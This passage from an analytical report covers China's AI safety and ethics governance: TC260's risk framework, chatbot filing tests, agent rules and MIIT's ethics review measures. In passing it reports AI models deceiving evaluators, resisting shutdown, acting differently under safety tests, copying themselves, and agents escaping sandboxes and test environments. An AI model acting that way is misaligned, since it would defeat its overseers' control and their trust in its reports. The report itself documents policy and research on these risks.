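| Political content | Application: content that threatens "ideological security", and "cognitive warfare". Inherent: illegal output from bad training data | Application: misleading deepfakes | Inherent: "illegal information" (违法信息) from manipulated models or bad data. Also on the list: ideological security and cognitive warfare | Present from the start, in more than one class |
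| Job loss | Application, under ethical risks: changes to "traditional views on employment" | Derivative: job displacement | Derivative: effects on social structure (社会结构) | Moved in 2.0 from application to the new derivative class |
| Loss of control | Application, under ethical risks: AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future" | Derivative: AI beyond human control. Also a governing principle | Inherent: models that deceive evaluators or refuse orders. Application: agents that launch attacks. Derivative: escape from human control | Moved in 2.0; in all three classes by 3.0 |

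The framework's treatment of loss of control changed the most. In 2024 TC260 described AI that gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take power from humans, and called this an ethical risk "in the future". American safety researchers would have recognised the description but probably wouldn't have classed it under ethics. In 2026 TC260 still listed an eventual escape from human control as a possible derivative risk, but it also listed deception and resistance to shutdown as present faults of models and cited reported cases. The change reflected the many such cases that researchers had published by then.

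The preface to version 3.0 and its note on shutdown are about humans losing control of the technology, and the framework also shows concern for social order. OhmyNews therefore draws too neat a contrast when it concludes from the list that Americans see AI risk as technology escaping from humans, while China sees it as technology escaping from the order of state and society.

Bias stayed in almost the same place on the list, but its wording changed. In 2024 TC260 listed ethnicity, religion, nationality and region as grounds for discriminatory content. The 2026 item lists no grounds and instead explains how bias arises, through the choice and weighting of features or through poor and narrow data. An engineer would find the 2026 wording more useful, while a lawyer for a rejected job applicant might prefer the 2024 wording, though it left out sex and age.

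In 2024, TC260's entry on jobs described changing views on employment, fertility and education, and a challenge to the "traditional social order", but did not mention people losing work. CAICT's 2018 white paper had been more direct. Wen says that version 2.0 added ethical considerations and challenges to employment as derivative risks.

TC260 has classified ethics differently across versions of the framework. In version 1.0, "ethical risks" were the last of four groups under application, after risks in cyberspace, in the physical world and to people's thinking. They covered discrimination, social order and loss of control. Since version 2.0, ethics has been mainly in the class of derivative risks, alongside effects on jobs and the environment. In version 3.0, the definition of that class describes ethical norms as something AI can damage, while the item on robots describes a lack of such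 norms as a cause of harm. Every version treats ethical problems as 安全 problems, and none gives them a class of their own.

### Where the classes came from

The distinction between inherent and derivative risks arose because engineers want to know whether to repair a system or restrict how people use it. They cannot learn this from a list of risks sorted by who is harmed.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, make the fullest case for sorting risks by cause. The team includes Fang Binxing, a computer scientist often called the father of China's Great Firewall. They divide risks into inherent 安全 and application 安全. Inherent risks arise from the model's own workings without malicious interference, while application risks arise when someone outside deliberately triggers them. They compare inherent 安全 to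 a person's constitution and application 安全 to the immune system. In their view, developers should make the model sturdier against inherent faults and put up barriers against outside attackers.

To test the scheme, the team collected 523 cases from 2021 to 2024, of which 143 were Chinese and 210 American. Six language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, filled in a standard card for each case, and human experts reviewed the cards on which the models disagreed. Of the cases, 255 involved inherent risks and 268 involved application risks. Hallucination, bias, unclear limits to a model's abilities, and privacy leaks counted as inherent. The application cases were all attacks, such as poisoned training data and manipulated prompts.

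TC260 uses the same two category names but sorts some risks differently. It counts poisoned data and malicious prompts as inherent risks because they exploit a weakness in the model, whereas Jia and colleagues count them as application risks because an outsider starts them. Anyone reporting that a Chinese expert considers a problem "inherent" therefore needs to specify which scheme the expert has in mind.

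They proposed the scheme to join two lines of work that they say have grown up separately, each with its own way of talking. One traces the technical causes of risk and serves engineers who fix problems, and the other studies harms to fairness, groups and cultural values and serves ethics and policy. The team is Chinese, but all nine works they cite for the two lines are in English, so they may be describing an international divide rather than one within Chinese research.

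Although the team specializes in cybersecurity, its grading ranks an ethics topic near the top and sets aside the main frontier risks. They score each risk on damage, reproducibility, ease of exploitation, number of people affected and ease of discovery. Systematic bias in lending or justice counts as high risk, the top of their three levels. They leave catastrophic risks off the scale because they consider them too uncertain and too bound up with other systems, and think they need a separate assessment by specialists. They also recommend that companies in high-risk fields set up an independent body to oversee both ethics and 安全.

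The derivative class does not appear in their scheme, and it is harder to say who first applied the word to AI. CAICT was using it in December 2024, when it divided risks into inherent and derivative. Three months earlier, TC260 had divided them into inherent and application risks. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, has all three classes. It looks like a merger of the two schemes, but TC260 may not have taken the derivative class from CAICT.

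Officials have since used the names loosely. In May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued a policy on agents that sorts risks into inherent, supply-chain and "application-derivative", according to the Mondaq guide. TC260 counts supply-chain risks as inherent, and treats application and derivative risks as separate classes. The day after version 3.0 came out, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", according to PTI's report on ETV Bharat. Fang's own circle does not use one scheme either. In *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Li, Qi and Fang borrow from ecology, and assess how faithful a system's output is, how far society has come to depend on it, and how well government can manage it. Chinese experts have not agreed on how to divide the subject, even though most of them call all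 of it 安全.

### What a single list proves

The framework is good evidence that China's internet regulator sees bias, privacy, jobs and loss of control as parts of one problem. It is much weaker evidence about what researchers think. The United States had a single official list too. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for AI risk that covered safety, security, privacy and fairness together, but the quarrel over the pause letter still broke out two months later.

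The framework also gives the risks on its list very unequal space. In the English text of version 3.0, TC260 spends about six pages on inherent risks, ten on application risks and three on derivative risks, while the appendix on agents runs to fourteen. Length partly reflects how much technical detail a subject needs, and agents were the newest subject in 2026, so the page counts do not measure how much TC260 cares about each risk. Still, a company that wanted to follow the framework would find far fewer detailed instructions on job losses and cultural diversity than on agents.

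The risks on the list differ more in how they are enforced than in how much space they get. Binding rules already cover political content and personal data, and Sheehan and Singer write of the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. Officials have begun to move from guidance to binding requirements on loss of control. The May 2026 policy named "operational loss of control" as a 安全 risk for agents, and Outlook India reports that China is drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Derivative risks, such as changes in the social structure, are harder to turn into rules because no single company is responsible for them, whereas an inspector can test whether a chatbot gives a forbidden answer or an agent stops on command.

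Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, an AI safety research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, told reporters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". The framework settles how risks are framed on the Chinese side, but their priority depends on which ones become standards that a company can fail to meet.

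## Standards that companies must meet: political content, discrimination, privacy and agents in one system

A company must file a chatbot with the CAC before offering it to the Chinese public, and 安全 has a fairly exact meaning in this filing. The company tests the chatbot for 31 kinds of risk and submits the results. The CAC and six other departments created the legal basis for this in July 2023, when they issued interim measures on generative AI. Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while officials finished those rules, and launched several major products after the rules took effect that August, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper.

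TC260 then worked out the tests, releasing a first draft in October 2023 and a final technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the following February. The government later turned the document into a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which has the same pass marks and took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is officially "recommended", but AI Safety in China (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, describes it as a requirement in practice, because companies have to submit their keyword lists and test data when they register.

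### From training data to launch

Before collecting training data, the company samples each source it wants to use, such as a website or an open dataset, and must leave out any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information". It samples the data again after collection, with the same limit, and then filters everything it has kept. The term covers discrimination by sex or age, breaches of copyright and invasions of privacy, as well as the pornography and dissent that its name suggests.

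The company also needs people's consent to train on their personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. To check this, an assessor samples at least 4,000 items of training data and looks for personal information that the company holds without consent or another legal ground. The October 2023 draft, which CSET translated, also required written consent in most cases for faces and other biometric data. TC260 had dropped this rule by February 2024.

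Workers then label examples that teach the model which answers are acceptable. A companion standard requires at least 200 such examples for each risk. The draft would have required safety examples to make up 30% of all labelled data, but the final version lowered the share to 3%, according to AI Safety in China.

Next the company tests the data and the finished model. The main figures in the national standard are:

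| What the company tests | Size of the pool | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | All data of each type, such as text or images | At least 4,000 items | 96% free of illegal and unhealthy content |
| Training data, checked with keywords and software | All data of each type | At least 10% | 98% free of it |
| The model's answers | At least 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | At least 1,000 questions for human checks, and the same for software checks | 90% free of all 31 risks |
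| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The 90% minimum applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering. Up to one in ten raw answers may therefore contain one of the risks, and the company has to catch those some other way. It must keep a keyword list of at least 10,000 entries and update it weekly.

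A chatbot that refused every question would pass the first refusal test but fail the second, which consists of questions it should answer. These cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health. A company therefore cannot complete its filing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss Chinese history, and at least nine in ten of the chatbot's answers must be free of the 31 risks.

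The company sends the regulator an assessment report with the results during filing, according to SESEC's *China's Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security*. Under the February 2024 document, three people had to sign a report that the company wrote itself: its legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment (who could be the head of cybersecurity), and the manager responsible for the legal part. TC260 did not require a signature from anyone who worked on ethics.

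The system depends a good deal on companies' honesty, since each company writes its own test questions and may grade the answers itself. CSET (2025) considers it unclear how closely companies will follow the standards while they rush to release new models.

### The 31 risks in order

The national standard sorts the 31 risks into five groups:

1. Violations of the "socialist core values" (8 risks), including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information.
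2. Discrimination (9 risks), by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, with a last item for other kinds.
3. Commercial violations (5 risks), such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
4. Violations of other people's rights (7 risks), such as defamation, harm to someone's mental health, invasion of privacy and misuse of personal information.
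5. Failures in services with higher requirements, such as medical information or counselling (2 risks): grossly inaccurate content, and content that does not help the user.

The same procedure covers all five groups. Questions meant to draw out separatist answers and questions meant to draw out sexist ones go into the same bank and count equally towards the 90% threshold. TC260's October 2023 draft listed ethnic discrimination twice, under socialist values and under discrimination, but the final document kept only the second entry.

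The procedure gives more weight to some risks than others. The company needs at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, while the other three groups have no minimum. It also needs at least 50 test questions for each risk in the first two groups, but only 20 for each risk in the other three. The test of questions the model should refuse covers only the first two groups.

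Privacy gets the least weight in this test. In a bank of 2,000 questions, only 40 might cover the two risks about privacy and personal information, and a model that got all 40 wrong could still score about 98%. The bank must include at least 450 questions on discrimination, so a model that got all of those wrong would fail. Companies still can't ignore privacy altogether, because there are separate privacy checks on training data.

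The discrimination test is also narrower than it looks, because the standard covers only generated content. It would catch a chatbot that insults people from a particular province, but not bank software that gives them worse loans. It therefore covers little of what an ethics researcher working on hiring or lending would study.

The drafters' English title translates 安全 as "security". CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" because they think the text deals mainly with accidents, not deliberate abuse.

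The drafters included DeepSeek, Baidu, the China University of Political Science and Law, the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security and Fudan University. Fudan computer scientists have also studied a frontier-risk question, whether models behave better when they detect a safety test. The university was therefore involved in both kinds of work, though not necessarily through the same people.

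### What became of the passage on long-term risks

TC260 did once include frontier risk. In the February 2024 document, it told companies to pay attention to the "long-term risks" of generative AI and to be cautious about systems that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also told them to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The October 2023 draft had no such passage.

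The passage had little practical effect. TC260 put it in chapter 4, the general provisions, and companies only had to assess themselves against chapters 5 to 8. The 31 risks do not include weapons, or models that deceive their users or copy themselves, so a company could satisfy every test without looking into any of these.

In May 2024 TC260 published a draft of the national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). The draft dropped the passage on long-term risks and replaced the general provisions with an overview of cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The final version does not mention long-term risks either. AI Safety in China concluded that the standards cover risks in today's models but not future ones.

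The drafters gave no reason in either text. They may have thought that a warning nobody knew how to test didn't belong in a standard made up of tests. That would fit with TC260's decision four months later to include such AI in the first version of its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. Or they may not have thought these risks mattered for chatbots.

The Chinese filing system separates harms that chatbots can cause now, such as political content, discrimination and privacy violations, from harms that stronger systems might cause later. In the American quarrel, critics of the pause letter wanted regulators to concentrate on present harms. The filing system does this, although many of the harms it checks for are political.

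### The China Media Project's questions

In 2025 China Media Project tried to find out how these rules affect actual models. A researcher asked three of them, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. He chose the question because the sample test questions mentioned earlier count efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as "undermining national unity". They also treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

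Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named no programmes and gave stock statements about the government's work to preserve every ethnic group's culture. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some Uyghur programmes, but added government-sponsored ones and a reminder about national unity. These answers, along with Zhipu's denial that Taiwan had democratised, are roughly what one would expect from the two refusal tests. The models replied, but gave answers that an assessor would be unlikely to mark down.

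Still, this is a small experiment. The researcher reports asking three models one question and Zhipu's model one more. He reached DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, an outside service, so its answer may differ from what users of DeepSeek's own app would get. He published before the national standard took effect, although the 2024 document already contained the same tests. Some of the sample questions came from a body that helped draft the standard, but companies write their own question banks, which may differ.

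He also did not test the same models on discrimination or privacy. The experiment supports his claim, against analysts who think Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging, that political control is a real part of 安全 in China. It gives less support to his stronger claim that political control comes first, because it does not compare political questions with the others. The larger keyword minimum for the first group of risks is better evidence for that claim.

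### Rules for agents

Screening a chatbot's answers does little to control an agent that can make payments or delete files. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued their policy on agents on 8 May 2026. The policy lists "operational loss of control", in Reuters' translation, alongside poisoned data, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms and system vulnerabilities. A CAC official explaining the policy to reporters also grouped privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control together, in a translation by the newsletter Sinocism.

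The officials' worry about loss of control seems to be that an agent will do things its user never approved, not that AI will take power from humanity. Their remedy, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), is to give users the final say and to sort decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent may make alone.

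The same chapter, which Geopolitechs translates as "Safeguarding Security Baselines", also covers ethics. It begins with laws and ethical norms, warns that agents may make children and old people addicted or emotionally dependent, and calls for coordination with AI ethics review. Like CAICT's January 2026 report, the policy discusses emotional dependence within a few paragraphs of loss of control.

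The policy sets no pass marks. Reuters reports that it requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, but the translated text reads more like a plan to develop tools for doing so. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the relevant regulators will decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, companies will mostly assess themselves.

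Geopolitechs also reported in May that many Chinese experts, whom it did not name, think the worst scenarios are overstated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and permissions, or switch it off. In July OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In August researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September Wang Lihong of the CAC called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. Officials now seem less sure that agents cannot get around the limits set for them.

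Unlike the chatbot standard, the rules for agents may become binding. Officials have approved a project to write a mandatory national standard, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026), and standard setters have published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that the mandatory standard would be the first of its kind in the world. It is still being drafted, so the tests an agent would have to pass are not yet known.

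Two related projects concern identity and data:

- The Standardization Administration plans to make its standards on identity codes for agents mandatory after trials, as described in SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). Codes of this kind could help investigators find out which agent took an action.
- A proposal at TC260's spring meeting would protect summaries and other data that an agent derives from personal or sensitive data as strictly as the original, according to SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026). It would also have two people verify some high-impact operations. The proposal therefore combines a privacy rule with a rule for keeping humans in control.

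### MIIT's benchmark

In July 2026 a research centre under MIIT invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness, and will cover 31 risks in five categories. The filing standard, which the same centre helped to draft, also has 31 risks in five categories, so the two lists are probably the same. The centre plans to combine automated stress tests with human checks, and to look for hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

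MIIT leads on AI ethics review, but it gave the benchmark to its centre for industrial information security, which will measure fairness and privacy along with content. Loss of control is not one of the benchmark's six dimensions, and for now officials are dealing with it mainly through the agent standards. If this continues, specialists who test chatbots for fairness and those who test agents for loss of control could end up on different projects, even though both groups would call their work 安全.

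## State ethics principles and review committees

The filing rules apply to chatbots that companies want to offer to the public, not to a hospital that trains a model on its patients' scans or a university team that builds a robot and never sells it. Chinese officials oversee such projects as a matter of 伦理 (ethics). Until 2022 they had issued little for AI beyond principles and norms, which carried no penalty for violations. Since 2023 they have required committees to review research in sensitive fields, and in March 2026 ten departments issued review rules specifically for AI.

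### The principles of 2019 and the norms of 2021

In 2019 the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance issued eight principles: harmony and friendship, fairness and justice, tolerance and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares them with seven requirements that a European Union expert group also published in 2019. The European list also includes safety, alongside fairness, privacy and human oversight, so treating safety as part of ethics was not distinctively Chinese.

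Fung and Etienne argue that the two groups meant different things by the same words. The Europeans used fairness to mean protecting particular people, and specified gender, ethnicity and disability. The Chinese committee wrote about upgrading all industries, narrowing the gaps between regions and preventing data monopolies. The Europeans wrote that AI must be fair, while the Chinese committee wanted developers to eliminate prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible". European privacy rules protect people from both companies and the state, but Fung and Etienne read the Chinese principle as protecting people only from companies and malicious outsiders, while the state keeps full access to their data.

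They trace these differences to Confucian and Enlightenment traditions, but two short documents are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Neither document was binding, so the firmer European wording did not by itself oblige any company to do more.

Fung and Etienne also wrote that the Chinese principles were "not paths to regulation", and that Chinese policy focused on what AI was doing, not what it might become. Both judgements soon needed qualifying. In September 2021 the same expert committee issued its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, partly to put the principles into practice. One of the six basic norms required that AI always stay under human control.

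The other norms were mostly about present harms. According to the science ministry's announcement, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), the committee considered public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. It also set 18 specific requirements for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The first article says the norms should promote "fairness, justice, harmony and 安全", so 安全 is a goal of ethics here, whereas TC260 lists ethics among the risks to 安全. A third norm, 保护隐私安全, can mean either "protect privacy and 安全" or "protect the 安全 of private information".

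CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), points out that the committee specified no method of enforcing the norms and no punishment for violating them.

### TC260's guide to "ethical 安全 risks"

On 5 January 2021, eight months before the norms came out, TC260 issued a guide to preventing "ethical 安全 risks" (伦理安全风险) in AI. The phrase makes ethics a field of 安全, like content or data.

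TC260 wrote the guide for anyone who researches, designs, manufactures or deploys AI, and set out precautions for each stage, including use by customers (SESEC 2021). The risks in SESEC's summary are damage to social values, infringement of individual rights, unfairness and blurred responsibility.

The guide reportedly also lists loss of control alongside discrimination. SESEC's summary does not confirm this, but describes the guide as a way to make AI "safe and controllable". If the report is right, TC260 was following its own precedent in 2024 when it put power-seeking AI under "ethical risks" in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Either way, TC260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards, was giving advice on fairness before the science ministry's experts had finished their norms.

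In its January 2026 draft guide to 安全 in the use of AI, TC260 still referred users to the 2021 guide for effects on "伦理安全" and insisted that final control stay with humans.

### From the Party's opinions to rules for AI

In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions on strengthening the governance of science and technology ethics. In its explanation of the 2026 measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展*, MIIT describes these opinions as the overall design for everything that followed. The opinions covered science in general, and according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), officials gradually gave AI the same priority as the life sciences.

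The science ministry and nine other departments followed with trial measures on ethics review in September 2023. These apply to every field and specify who reviews a project and how. Geopolitechs describes the system as self-review by institutions, with outside experts for high-risk cases. The high-risk list already included AI that can mobilise public opinion, AI that makes highly autonomous decisions, and systems that closely combine people and machines.

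In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum repeated the call to strengthen ethics governance and asked for an "AI 安全 oversight system", giving each subject its own phrase. MIIT cites the ethics phrase to explain why it wrote rules for AI, and gives the growth of algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as practical reasons.

MIIT published a draft of those rules on 7 August 2025. The final version, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), or "Trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services", is dated 20 March 2026. MIIT announced it at the start of April, and it took effect immediately. The measures adapt the general 2023 procedure to AI, mainly by changing what applicants submit and what reviewers examine.

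### How a committee reviews a project

The measures apply to AI research and development that may raise ethical problems for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do such work are responsible for their own reviews and must set up an ethics committee, as the 2023 measures require. They must give it staff, offices and money, and let it work independently.

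Geopolitechs reads this as requiring every organisation that develops AI to have a committee. That is probably too strong, because organisations with no committee, or an inadequate one, can pay an outside "service centre", which a provincial government or ministry sets up with an existing institution. The August 2025 draft, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), limited the duty to units "with the necessary prerequisites", but the final text drops those words.

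A committee needs members with backgrounds in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five must attend an ordinary review meeting, from these different backgrounds. They may invite outside advisers, who cannot vote. The reviewers concentrate on six questions:

1. **Human wellbeing.** Does the project have scientific and social value, and are its risks reasonable for its benefits?
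2. **Fairness.** Did the developers choose the training data sensibly, and have they taken steps against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨)?
3. **Control and trust.** Can the system cope with extreme conditions and interference? Can users direct it and step in? Is there a plan for monitoring and emergencies?
4. **Transparency.** Do the developers disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks, and can they explain its workings?
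5. **Responsibility.** Do logs record each stage well enough for someone to trace a fault?
6. **Privacy.** Do the developers protect private data when they collect, store and use it?

Privacy had no heading of its own in the draft. The drafters also added privacy to the measures' list of principles and removed intellectual property.

In an invented example of the procedure, a company in Hefei with forty employees wants to build software that sends out a city's ambulances without a human dispatcher. The company has no ethics committee, so the project's leader applies to a service centre. She submits a plan covering the algorithm, the source of the call records, the tests and the intended users, along with an ethical risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed pledge to follow the rules.

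The centre first decides which procedure to use. Two or more members can do a simplified review if a project is no riskier than daily life, and an emergency review takes up to 72 hours. Neither fits, so the centre holds a full meeting. The lawyer asks whether callers agreed to this use of their medical details. Ambulances used to reach the outlying districts late, and the ethicist asks whether the software will learn to treat this as normal. The engineer asks what happens when the network fails, and whether a dispatcher can overrule the software. Someone asks about the drivers' shifts, because software that cuts waiting times by removing their breaks could count as algorithmic exploitation.

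The centre has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it. Suppose it asks for a button that returns control to the dispatcher, then approves the revised plan. The company still can't go ahead, because software that makes autonomous decisions where people's health is at risk needs a second review by outside experts.

The company applies to the provincial authority, which appoints a panel. The panel considers whether the centre's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and answers within 30 days. The province may hand this work to a service centre, but not to the one that did the original review. The company's own centre then makes the final decision in light of the panel's opinion, and checks the project again at least every six months instead of the usual twelve. If the company later wants to remove the dispatcher's button, that will change the risk enough for both reviews to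 start again.

In this case one meeting covers subjects from both of the English-speaking fields, AI ethics and AI safety: unequal service, working conditions, privacy and human control of an autonomous system. But the drafters did not require anybody on the committee to have studied loss of control, or any kind of 安全. An engineer who works on applications might know how to test a stop button but not how to test whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

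### Which projects outside experts review again

An annex to the measures lists three kinds of project that need the second review:

- systems combining people and machines that strongly affect human behaviour, emotions, life or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness (社会意识);
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with 安全 risks or risks to personal health.

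This list combines three concerns that the English-speaking fields treat separately. A brain implant that alters mood would fall under medical ethics, and a driverless crane under safety engineering. A recommendation algorithm that could bring crowds onto the streets is listed mainly because it might disturb political order, although a European ethicist might also worry about manipulation. CSET's translators write that reviewers must confirm that a technology does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The draft's term is "public order", so the reference to the Party is the translators' interpretation, but the item on public opinion supports it.

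That item also overlaps almost completely with the CAC's work. According to the law firm Han Kun, in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), rules in force since March 2022 already require the provider of a recommendation algorithm that can influence opinion or mobilise society to file it and carry out a 安全 assessment. Both sets of rules use the same phrase for the capacity to mobilise society (社会动员能力). Under Article 26 of the ethics measures, a project can skip the second review if officials already control it through filing, registration or a licence that includes ethics among its conditions. MIIT says this will reduce the burden on companies.

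The exemption means that the most political projects on the ethics list are also the most likely to avoid expert review. A news app's recommendation algorithm could need outside review only from the CAC, while the ambulance software, which does not affect public opinion, would still have to go to the expert panel. How often this happens depends on whether officials count a filing as covering ethics, which the measures do not specify. A chatbot's filing does include tests for discrimination and privacy violations. Geopolitechs writes that companies must also submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but the measures contain no such requirement.

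Frontier risk gets less attention. The list does not include weapons, cyberattacks or models that deceive their makers. A laboratory's most capable model might qualify because the public will use it as a chatbot or because it will run machinery, but not because of its capability alone. The draft required applicants to assess the risks from "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of the technology, but the final text requires them to cover only its expected application. A team building a model to design medicines therefore no longer has to address its possible use in designing a nerve agent, although a committee could still raise the matter when it weighs risks against benefits. The ten departments did not explain the change.

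Anyone worried about frontier risk would see this as a missed opportunity. The chatbot standard tests products that companies want to launch, whereas an ethics committee sees projects during development, including ones that will never reach the public. A dangerous model inside a laboratory would show up first in ethics review, if the committee had instructions to look for it.

### Whether ethics is a separate track

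Ethics review and 安全 are largely separate in their administration. MIIT leads on ethics review and interprets the measures, while the CAC leads on most kinds of 安全. The science ministry coordinates ethics supervision for science as a whole, and organisations register their committees and high-risk projects on a national platform for science ethics. A company filing a chatbot deals with the CAC instead.

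The CAC nevertheless helped to issue the ethics measures. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) lists it among the ten issuing departments, and it was also among the eleven behind the draft. This alone proves little, since the agriculture ministry and the central bank also signed the document, and Chinese ministries often issue rules jointly.

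Article 26 is better evidence against separate tracks, because it lets a 安全 procedure replace part of an ethics procedure. The penalties also connect 安全 and ethics. For violations, the draft named only the Law on Progress of Science and Technology and referred generally to other laws. The final version also names the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The drafters may have added the Cybersecurity Law because its new article on AI mentions ethical norms. The measures set no fines of their own, so to punish a company for a bad ethics review, an official would have to find a breach of one of these laws.

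MIIT also links ethics to 安全, saying in its explanation that governing AI ethics is necessary to hold the "bottom line" of science and technology 安全 (筑牢科技安全底线), keep technology beneficial and keep industry growing. The ministry leads on ethics but also does some 安全 work through its safety benchmark, just as TC260 has written about ethics.

The claim is therefore right about the paperwork but mostly wrong about the subject matter. It also does not show whether the same people do both kinds of work, since a company may send its lawyers to the ethics committee and its security engineers to the CAC.

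### The pilot, the action plan and actual reviews

MIIT began testing the system soon after it issued the measures. On 9 May 2026 it announced a pilot in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI innovation, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The report gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the ethical risks that made it necessary. (Officials have also issued separate rules on humanlike AI services.)

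Each province had until 20 May to nominate one or two cities, and the pilot runs from 1 June to 30 November. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026), the cities are to set up committees and service centres, carry out reviews and turn methods that work into standards. MIIT wants more than five such standards. The cities will also build a database of ethics risk cases and try out certification for the way organisations manage AI ethics. Provincial authorities must organise at least three expert re-reviews, and MIIT will use the results to update the list of high-risk projects. Cities that do well can expect publicity, favourable policies and funding.

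A minimum of three re-reviews in six months is very low for an industry the size of China's, which suggests that MIIT expected few projects to reach the expert panels at first, either because the exemption would remove many or because the panels did not yet exist. The funding also gives cities a reason to report success. A city that refused several projects would have more to explain to local companies than one that approved them all with small changes.

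*GT Voice*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, called the pilot a shift from advocating ethical norms to implementing them. It used "security risks" and "ethical challenges" together, illustrated the second with fairness, discrimination and respect for others, and did not mention loss of control.

MIIT has taken the same approach abroad. It helped release an action plan on international AI ethics governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, within the framework of two United Nations agreements, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the plan calls for countries to manage ethics throughout an AI system's life and to grade risks. MIIT will encourage developers to share tools for explaining models, protecting privacy and reducing bias. It also promises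 to protect women, children, older people and people with disabilities, and to promote cooperation with developing countries.

Fung and Etienne found that the Europeans wrote about vulnerable people while the Chinese wrote about industries and regions. By 2026 MIIT was writing about both. Its international audience may have influenced its wording here, but reviewers under the domestic measures are also meant to consider discrimination and access to opportunities. Xinhua's report on the plan does not mention weapons, deception or loss of control.

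Outsiders have few ways to learn what committees decide. Organisations must report annually to the national platform on their committees and high-risk projects, and the science ministry shares the information with other departments. The measures do not require anyone to publish decisions or the reasons for them, or to count refusals. The pilot cities will write their summary reports after November. If MIIT opens the database of risk cases to researchers, the database could reveal more than the reports, because it would show whether local reviewers had recorded any failures of control alongside the cases of discrimination.

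## Draft AI laws written by scholars

MIIT's ethics measures and the CAC's chatbot rules come from government departments. China still has no statute covering AI as a whole, but two groups of scholars have each drafted one. TC260 could simply list discrimination and loss of control together, but anyone drafting a law has to decide whether a company must answer to the same office for preventing both and pay the same fine for neglecting either.

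Both drafts are proposals by scholars, not government bills. A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, wrote the Model AI Law (人工智能示范法) and has revised it several times. A group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law wrote the other, known as the Scholars' Draft (学者建议稿).

### The two teams

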